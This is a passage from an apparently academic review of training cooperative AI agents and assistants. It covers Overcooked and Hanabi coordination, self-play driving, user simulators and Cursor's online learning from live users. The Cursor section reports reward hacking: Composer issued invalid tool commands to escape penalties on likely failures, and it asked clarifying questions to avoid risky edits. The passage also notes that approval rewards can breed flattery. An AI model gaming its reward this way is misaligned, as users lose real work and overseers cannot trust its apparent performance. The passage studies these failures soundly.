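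Their results were weaker in a version with more solutions that were equally good, where either a green pair or a pink pair of squares earned the reward. In the original arrangement, CEC averaged 0.40, FCP 0.25 and plain self-play 0.08.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, about five hours at the simulator's top speed. The researchers left the five standard kitchens out of the training set, but the agents had still seen those kitchens' walls with the equipment in other places.

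CEC had the highest average cross-play score in the standard kitchens, even though the competing agents had trained in them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored zero. Jha and colleagues infer that an agent trained in one kitchen memorises movements, such as going to the third square from the left, while an agent trained in many learns the steps of making soup.

The researchers then had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly more than FCP (p < .001) but less than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. People nevertheless rated CEC agents as better partners than E3T agents, finding them more adaptable, more consistent and less frustrating, and they collided with CEC agents least. The difference was clearest for CEC agents that were briefly trained further in the test kitchen, which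 people rated significantly higher than E3T (p < .01).

Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents' tendency to adapt explains both results. An agent that gets out of the way is pleasant to work with, but it also goes along with a person's poor strategy. An E3T agent trained for one kitchen is useless in another, so E3T's higher score doesn't show that noisy self-play is the better method in general.

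### Varying the kitchens and the partners

Separate CEC runs can still learn different habits, because an arbitrary convention such as "pass on the right" works equally well in millions of kitchens. Zhang and colleagues found that in one Coordination Ring position, some CEC agents usually set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In another game, two players had to meet at either of two goals. CEC agents coped with new goal positions, but when their partners were new too, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

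Combining the two kinds of variety is difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partner to CEC, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that learning from such varied experience requires a larger network and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a two-stage method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several CEC agents separately and save early, middle and late versions of each, as in FCP. A new agent then trains with these fixed partners across generated kitchens. Its objective is

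the average over m and πᵢ of J(π, πᵢ; m) − λ · (error in predicting the next state).

To predict the next state, the agent has to account for both how the kitchen works and what its partner will do. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction term.

The finished agents seem to estimate how skilled their partner is. In one Coordination Ring position, the agent holds an onion next to a pot that contains one onion, while a pot farther away contains two. If its partner is well trained, the agent usually uses the nearer pot, which is more efficient if the partner brings the next onion. It tends to add the third onion to the farther pot when its partner is weak, so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate a person's skill from the network's internal state, and these estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had.

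A study with 73 people compared CECP with CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five in the same two kitchens, although it had trained in neither, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the other five learns from human data, so the study cannot show that varied kitchens and partners replace human data. The study also left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with people, as well as GAMMA and GOAT.

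Practising with different partners in many kitchens seems to matter more than making the partners as different as possible. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population act in the same situation. On average, CECP's partners differed slightly less than those of FCP, MEP or CoMeDi, so the advantage probably doesn't come from more varied partners.

### Self-play driving

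The largest experiment with varied self-play is in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to control cars, pedestrians and cyclists without any recordings of human driving. They used a simulator called Gigaflow, which varied the conditions on artificial maps. According to *SHRED* (2026), the road users differed mainly in the settings given to the shared network, and all moved under the same physical model.

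The policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. This is a self-play score, because the other road users were copies of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy outperformed earlier systems in recorded real-world traffic. This result is stronger evidence, although recorded drivers cannot respond to the agent.

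Researchers disagree about whether self-play needs a human anchor. Chang and colleagues accept that Gigaflow's policy is robust but warn that agents trained only for reward may drive unpredictably and coordinate badly with people, so they add an anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) raises the concern that an anchor ties the agent to the recorded data and prevents it from exploring other behaviour. Experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) support using an anchor, but the plain self-play agents they tested were not Gigaflow's, and more varied training might have narrowed the difference.

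Gigaflow's results may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to follow the same approach, but the resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

### Programs written by coding agents

The agents discussed so far learn a game from scratch. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead asked language models to write a program that plays it. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and revising code. Each agent received the rules of a game and had two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written programs. It could test a draft by pairing it with a copy of the same draft or with other partners the agent wrote, but it had no access to programs from other runs, the internet or the simulator's source code.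 The finished program played without help from the language model.

Chirra and colleagues repeated this six times per model, with differently worded instructions, and paired programs from separate runs. The table gives cross-play scores in Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens. The population column shows the best score among FCP, MEP and GAMMA, and the last column shows scores for programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

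| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Best population method | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 4 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 83 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 7 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |

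OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also beat every earlier method in all six kitchens, and programs written by different models generally worked well together. The programs track what the partner does, signal which convention they will use, and switch when the partner departs from it. The population methods are weak baselines here, since most of their agents scored badly even with copies of themselves.

The result depends on both the model and the instructions. Programs written by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 8 in Test-Time Simple. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score as high as possible with copies of themselves, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher, but whose scores also dropped more in cross-play. A capable model can therefore invent private conventions as readily as self-play does, but it avoids them when asked to cooperate with strangers.

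### Written conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: a pair of human proxies trained on recorded games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that follows the H-group conventions published by human players. Some coding agents received only the rules, and others also received a written description of the basic H-group conventions.

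| Agent | Own copy | Cross-play | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

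The agents in the first row, trained by self-play with a bonus for varied actions, cooperate almost perfectly across training runs but do badly with both kinds of human-like partner. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which discourages private codes. The resulting agent does well with the human proxies but scores only 5.19 with a partner that expects the H-group conventions.

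Written conventions help with partners who follow them. They raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than 5 points but did not improve its score with the human proxies. The programs also play less skilfully than trained networks, possibly because it is hard to write code that tracks everything revealed during a long game.

The hybrid combines the two approaches. A neural network learns by self-play, with an added term that rewards it for matching the program's choices:

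self-play objective + 0.2 · average of log π(the program's action).

Lerer and Peysakhovich used the same kind of term in 2018, but with actions recorded from the group of artificial agents that their agent would join. Here a program translated from a page of conventions replaces the recordings. The hybrid scored highest with both kinds of partner, and it scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Its lead with the human proxies may be smaller than it appears in the table, because Dizdarević and colleagues had measured 21.04 for an agent trained without human data.

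No people played with any of these programs. Chirra and colleagues say their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### Does pretraining count as human data?

Chirra and colleagues' coding agents need no human data for Overcooked in the narrow sense that no one was recorded playing. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, some of which describes these games. When the agents are given Hanabi conventions, they also depend directly on knowledge that players worked out and wrote down.

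The researchers questioned four of the models to find out how much they already knew. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe what made them difficult, yet its programs outperformed every earlier method in those kitchens. The two Claude models named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. In two new kitchens designed by the researchers, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents. Remembered solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the Overcooked results.

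The models knew Hanabi better, earning 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the H-group conventions, though only 42% to 75% on applying them to examples. This knowledge may be one reason Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot when given only the rules.

Pretraining also makes the runs less independent. Two self-play agents that start from different random settings share only the game and the training method, whereas two programs written by the same language model share everything the model learned beforehand, including which solution seems most natural. Programs written by different companies' models also work together, but those models probably learned from much of the same text.

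This common background weakens the claim that self-play feedback alone produced the coordination. The background could still help a model work with people, who also rely on shared ideas about what an action means. In the corridor, a model that has read about the local custom could start on the right, but it would not learn that custom from any amount of self-play.

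## Language assistants trained with simulated and real users

Researchers who train conversational assistants usually instruct one language model to act as a user and train another to help it. The first model, called a user simulator, stands in for a person during training, as the cloned cook does in Overcooked. This approach is appealing because language models have already learned from so much human writing, and it does not require recording how people behave.

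Conversation is a harder test than the games for the claim that human data is unnecessary. A cook in Overcooked has six possible actions, while a user can type anything, change their mind halfway through, or forget to mention an essential fact.

### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) uses a typical training loop. Each simulated conversation starts with a goal, such as rewriting a text more concisely. The simulator sees the goal, but the assistant sees only the conversation. They take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or has written five messages, a limit that covers 91% of the real conversations in the paper's dataset. Two other language models then read the goal and the whole conversation, and each scores the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant's reward is the average of the two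 scores.

The training method, GRPO, runs several conversations about the same goal and compares their rewards. In its simplest form, every reply in conversation i receives the same credit:

(Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If four conversations score 5, 6, 6 and 7, training makes the replies in the highest-scoring one more likely and those in the lowest-scoring one less likely. The assistant can learn to ask about a missing detail this way, because a question that achieves nothing by itself may raise the score of the whole conversation.

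Suppose the conversation so far is o and the assistant replies with a. The next situation the assistant faces is the old conversation plus a and the user's next message u, and its probability is

P(next situation) = U(u | o, a, z),

where U is the simulator. The user is therefore part of the assistant's environment, as the cloned cook was in Overcooked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, also treat people this way in a survey of models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond. They count a user's reply, like a web page or the output of a program, as something such a model has to predict.

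A language model playing a user tends to be cooperative, well organised and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with such a model encounters a narrow range of conversations, much as a cooking agent trained by self-play encounters only the situations that two efficient copies create. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the assistant and the role-playing user even came from the same model family, Qwen2.5.

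### An experiment that changes only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained several assistants from the same small model, with the same judges and training method, and changed only the simulator. One simulator, the plain role-player, was a larger model told to act as a user with a certain goal. A second version began with a real user's first message and improvised the rest. A third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers.

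The researchers built the last simulator by behaviour cloning, fine-tuning the same larger model on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After filtering, the simulator learned from 268,636 conversations, while a typical cloned cook learned from about 16 games. During training, the simulator also started from real first messages.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants.

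| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player brought no detectable benefit when the assistant interacted with people, although its reward had risen during training. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the context, but some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something short.

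The role-player and the fine-tuned simulator both started from a model already trained on a lot of human text. General knowledge of how people write was therefore not enough here, and recordings of people using an assistant helped. However, the study with people included only the plainest role-player, and part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may come from its real opening messages, which that role-player lacked. Because both assistants continue from the same history, the side-by-side format measures which gives the better next reply, not which would have led to the better document.

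The other simulators appear in a test on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations withheld from the WildChat release. Each conversation comes with a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do. The last three columns of the table below show the average score, out of 100, that the judges gave each assistant when it talked to a simulated user. The newer simulator learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and no assistant trained with it.

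| Simulator used in training | WildBench items satisfied | Tested with the plain role-player | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Tested with the newer fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
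| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Real opening messages and personas both helped, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of WildBench comparisons. The simulator-trained assistant has some advantage on WildBench, because the benchmark and the simulator's training data come from the same collection. This may partly explain why it beat the untrained assistant in 68.4% of comparisons on WildBench but only 58.1% with people recruited elsewhere.

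The tests with different simulators resemble cross-play. The trained assistants all look about equally good with the plain role-player, but their scores differ by up to ten points with the newer fine-tuned simulator. The gap also grows during a conversation with the fine-tuned simulator. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with that simulator to one trained with a role-player and real first messages. They found little change from turn to turn when a role-player acted as the user. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with a role-player fell faster.

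Even a test with a different simulator from the one used in training can overstate how much an assistant has improved. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when both were tested with the fine-tuned simulator, yet people did not prefer it. The judges that gave these scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned partly to write what those judges score highly.

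### Larger simulators and tasks with a right answer

Suh and colleagues tested whether larger models imitate users better. They first replaced the role-player with newer and stronger Qwen3 models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, keeping the same personas. The resulting assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench items, which was not significantly different from the 57.7% with the original role-player. Assistants trained with simulators fine-tuned on real messages satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the items when the simulators had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with most of the improvement coming from the largest model. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model reproduces more of what real users do.

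The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied more items than the one trained with the plain role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues think the assistant's problem-solving ability mostly determines the result on tasks with a correct answer. Similarly, self-play agents did well in cross-play in the kitchens where they had little to agree on.

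The main assistants in these experiments had 3 billion parameters and another set had 1.5 billion, far fewer than the leading assistants have. A stronger assistant might already cope with confusing users, so the benefit could be smaller for larger models. All the conversations were in English.

Like the cloned cooks, the fine-tuned simulator may respond unrealistically to unfamiliar behavior. It learned only from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its errors may grow as the new assistant changes, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest branching short simulations from points in real conversations, which leaves less time for errors to build up but would also give the assistant less chance to learn strategies whose benefits come late. As an alternative, they discuss periodically collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator, much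 as Carroll and colleagues proposed for Overcooked.

### When a role-playing user was enough

An earlier study found that training with a role-playing user did help people. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant that would help users work out what they want. Ordinary training scores each reply by itself, which favours a complete-looking answer over a useful question. They instead scored a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue:

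reward of a reply = average of R over the simulated continuations,

R = task score − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity score.

The task score compares the result with a reference, such as a published article or the correct solution to a problem. The second term penalises long conversations, and another language model rates how engaging the assistant was. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between the quality of the training signal and the computation required.

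In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about such choices. A judge that considered only the immediate reply rated the untrained model's answer as more helpful, but the question scored much higher once the simulation ran two or three turns ahead.

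Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with one of three assistants: an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained version. Compared with the untrained model, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Of the people who used it, 56.9% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. The model instructed to ask questions worked less well than the trained version. People took longer with it, and one complained that it kept asking the same things.

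This result limits the conclusion from the 2026 experiment, because both studies used role-playing simulators and similar writing tasks. Several differences could explain why only one found a benefit. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant and a reward that used a reference text and penalized length. Their participants rated a whole session with one assistant, while participants in Suh and colleagues' study compared single replies. People comparing single replies may undervalue a clarifying question, because its benefit comes later. Wu and colleagues did not compare different simulators, so their study doesn't show whether real user data would have helped further.

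The trained model also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90% for the untrained model. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

### Simulators that know the answer

In many tasks, the simulated user is told exactly what the finished work should look like. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ColBench, in which an assistant writes a Python function or designs a web page from a vague request. The simulated user has the reference code or page. For code, it answers the assistant's questions in a sentence or two, and for web pages, it describes how the assistant's page differs from the reference. Ten hidden tests then check the function, or a program measures how similar the two pages look.

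A reward at the end of ten turns does not show which turn helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the critic, which sees the reference while the assistant does not. They gave the critic pairs of conversations about the same task and trained it to give the turns of the more successful one a higher total score. The assistant then wrote 16 possible replies at each turn, the critic ranked them, and training made replies from the upper half more likely than replies from the lower half. This stage used saved conversations and did not need the simulator again.

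An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 6.9% of the programming tasks without asking anything and 22.4% when it could talk to the simulated user. With the critic's help, its success rate rose to 40.4%, matching GPT-4o's. With a critic that could not see the reference, the rate was only 31.2%. All these results come from simulated collaborators. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the desired product, and such a person could not answer questions as precisely as the simulator.

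In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on a wider set of skills. They built eight environments for tasks such as booking travel, persuading a user, using tools for a customer and guessing what a user is thinking of, and kept three for testing. A 32-billion-parameter model played the user in training, and GPT-4o played the user in the tests. The best 8-billion-parameter assistant had an average score of 0.57 across the environments, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-4o.

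They also replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games. In one of them, the 4-billion-parameter assistant identified 25 of 41 items with GPT-4o as the user and 32 of 41 with people. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. A simulated user can therefore be either more or less helpful than a person. People did not play with an untrained assistant, so the experiment shows that the trained assistants could work with people, but not how much the training contributed.

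Qian and colleagues found that agents generally scored higher when trained with GPT-4o as the user than with the cheaper model. But GPT-4o was also the user in testing, and the researchers think this match explains much of the gain. Agents trained with a human model had the same advantage when tested with a human proxy.

### Users who leave things out

In Overcooked, training with weak partners prepared an agent for a wider range of people. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants benefit in the same way from training with users who give incomplete information. They kept the simulated user unchanged but replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]" before the assistant saw them. If a user asks for a table for four and then mentions the day, the assistant might receive only the request for the table, and the user doesn't know that anything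 is missing.

The assistants handled shop customers' requests in the τ²-bench benchmark, and travel and restaurant bookings in the ToolWOZ benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks that 4-billion-parameter assistants completed when they received every sentence and when each sentence had a 40% chance of disappearing.

| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
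|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| GRPO with full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| GRPO with 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO with 40% missing | 51.0% | 42.7% | 87.1% | 81.5% |

Ordinary training with users who gave incomplete replies did not make assistants better at serving those users. Neither mixing complete and incomplete replies nor gradually increasing the amount of missing text helped by more than the normal variation between runs.

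When Bao and colleagues warned the assistant that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions about five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate hardly changed. It also marked as missing about half of the details it had already received. One question at the right moment recovered far more than a question after every incomplete reply, so the assistant mainly needed to learn what was missing and when to ask.

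GRPO teaches this poorly because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Asking for the missing date earns as much credit as repeating a failed search. The proposed alternative, STAGPO, has the assistant write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training then finds turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, and gives extra credit to those that led to better results.

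STAGPO raised the success rate on ToolWOZ with incomplete user replies from 74.8% to 81.5%, with a smaller gain on τ²-bench. The size of the ToolWOZ gain is uncertain because three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. The experiment also covers only one kind of user who gives incomplete replies. A real person may leave something out because they don't know it matters, or may be unable to answer when asked.

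The contrast with Overcooked is plausibly due to missing information. An agent paired with a clumsy cook faces new situations, but it can still see the whole kitchen and work out what to do. When a sentence is missing, the assistant lacks information it needs to earn the reward. Practice with difficult partners helps only if the agent can find a good response and can tell from the reward that it was good.

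### Simulators that report their own satisfaction

Most training loops use a separate judge to estimate how satisfied the simulated user would be. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained the simulator to make this estimate itself. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden note with its thoughts about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and other details such as whether the assistant followed instructions. The average rating over a conversation can serve as the assistant's reward.

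WildChat records what users wrote but not how satisfied they were, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer the notes for 238,636 user turns. The simulator therefore learned from real users' words and Gemini's guesses about their opinions. Naous and colleagues compared the models' satisfaction estimates with people's own ratings of 909 conversations. The correlation was 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter simulator and 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34. The simulators estimate satisfaction better than chance, but they are often wrong.

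The researchers then trained assistants with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on WildBench.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden notes | Separate judge | 41.1% |
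| Fine-tuned with hidden notes | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

Training without the judge took less than half the computation and did not lower the score. With a separate judge, fine-tuning the simulator on real messages added only about one percentage point over role-playing, whereas Suh and colleagues had found a difference of about five points between two types of simulator that both began with a real first message. The newer study used smaller simulators and assistants and rewarded each turn, and any of these differences could have reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. WildBench scores one reply to a fixed conversation, so these results do not show how the assistants would do with people.

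### Learning from live users

A company with enough users can learn from them instead of from simulators. Users seldom say directly what they think of the assistant's work, however. In the notes that Naous and colleagues generated for WildChat, about 14% of user turns contained criticism and 1% contained praise. Companies can instead look at what users do with the assistant's work.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published two accounts of this. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned these decisions into a reward. Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance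 of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent without a separate program to filter its suggestions. The actual reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because old data shows how users reacted to choices the model may no longer make. Cursor therefore releases an updated version, collects new reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours and can draw on a large amount of data, because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

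Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

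RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the same idea. The developers modified a coding plugin to report a success when the user accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab, and a failure when the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds. This needs no model of human preferences, but it counts a programmer who is still thinking after ten seconds as having rejected the suggestion.

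Cursor's second account is about Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. In the process they described in March 2026, Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on internal tests and releases the updated version, as often as every five hours.

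When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. But the measurements come from people doing their own work, unlike those in the simulator studies.

An assistant trained with real users can still exploit a badly designed reward. Cursor initially discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these attempts were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.

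Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have dropped sharply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward. CollabLLM's training also encouraged clarifying questions, but it did so because they helped the user later.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to detect with live users, who complain when their work doesn't get done, than in a simulator, where cheating just produces a higher score. This works only if someone monitors the complaints and the reward reflects what users want. Rewarding users' approval can also encourage flattery or manipulation, which people may not notice. Mistakes the model learns from live users also reach real people within hours, whereas early failures can happen in a simulator without harming anyone.

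User feedback may also become rarer as assistants take on longer jobs. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent working in the background may get one only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

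## What the agent is rewarded for

Cursor had to change Composer's reward twice because the model had learned to score well without helping programmers. Games like Overcooked and Hanabi largely avoid this problem, because their rules define success and all the players know them. Most research on coordination therefore accepts the game's score as the goal and studies only how an agent can score well with a human partner. Outside games, an assistant often starts without knowing what the person wants, and critics argue that it should be trained for that situation.

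### What a task score leaves out

The score in Overcooked teaches an untrained agent very little at first, because the agent moves almost at random and will seldom complete a whole soup by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave extra rewards for three steps along the way: putting an onion in a pot, picking up a plate while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup with a plate. Researchers call this reward shaping. The extra rewards shrank to zero during training:

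reward = soup points + max(0, 1 − t/T) · extra rewards.

Here t is the number of training steps so far, and T is the step at which the extra rewards end. T was 2.5 to 3.5 million for self-play agents and 1 to 6 million for human-model agents, depending on the kitchen. If the extra rewards had stayed, an agent might have learned to put down a plate and pick it up again instead of serving soup.

The soup score does not depend on who did the work. An agent can leave the cooking to a competent partner, as some of Carroll and colleagues' agents did with the clone, or it can do everything itself and treat the person as something in its way. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent and a person on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle towards the person and take a coin,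 or pull it away so that the person can take the coin. The task score is the same, but the person may enjoy the game only in the second case.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent rewarded only for its own work may learn to keep the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### Goals that only the person knows

An assistance game keeps the shared reward but hides part of it from the agent. Let θ be the person's goal, such as the house they want to build. The person knows θ, while the agent sees only what has happened so far. Both try to maximise

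J(π_H, π_R) = average of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ),

where aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the agent, and γ discounts later rewards. The average covers all the goals the person might have, so the agent can raise its return by finding out which one applies. Two research groups introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The judge-scored conversations of Suh and colleagues resemble an assistance game, because the assistant never sees the user's goal.

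In such a game, asking or waiting can be the best move. Suppose an assistant is about to build a wall, and there is a 70% chance that the person wants wood and a 30% chance they want stone. The right wall earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Asking a question subtracts 1 point for the person's time, and waiting to see which block the person lays first subtracts 2.

| Choice | Average reward |
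|---|---|
| Build in wood now | 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 10 = 4 |
| Ask, then build | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Wait and watch, then build | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Building without asking would be best only if the assistant were more than 95% sure of the material. But the value of asking also depends on how accurate the answer is. If people named the right material only 75% of the time, the expected reward for asking would be 0.75 · 10 − 0.25 · 10 − 1 = 4, no more than for building in wood without asking. An assistant therefore needs a realistic model of how people reveal their goals.

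Conventions matter here too. A person who lays a wooden block reveals a wish for wood only if someone who wanted stone would have done something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot can learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who start without a common language and play T rounds. If both follow the paper's learning algorithms, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from that level shrinks like T^(−1/4), or like T^(−1/2) if the two agree beforehand on what sequences of human actions mean. After 10,000 rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, so even a small agreed code makes learning much faster.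 Real people, however, will not follow the prescribed algorithm.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant does not. If d(s, θ) is the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken, the reward for a step from s to s′ is

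d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

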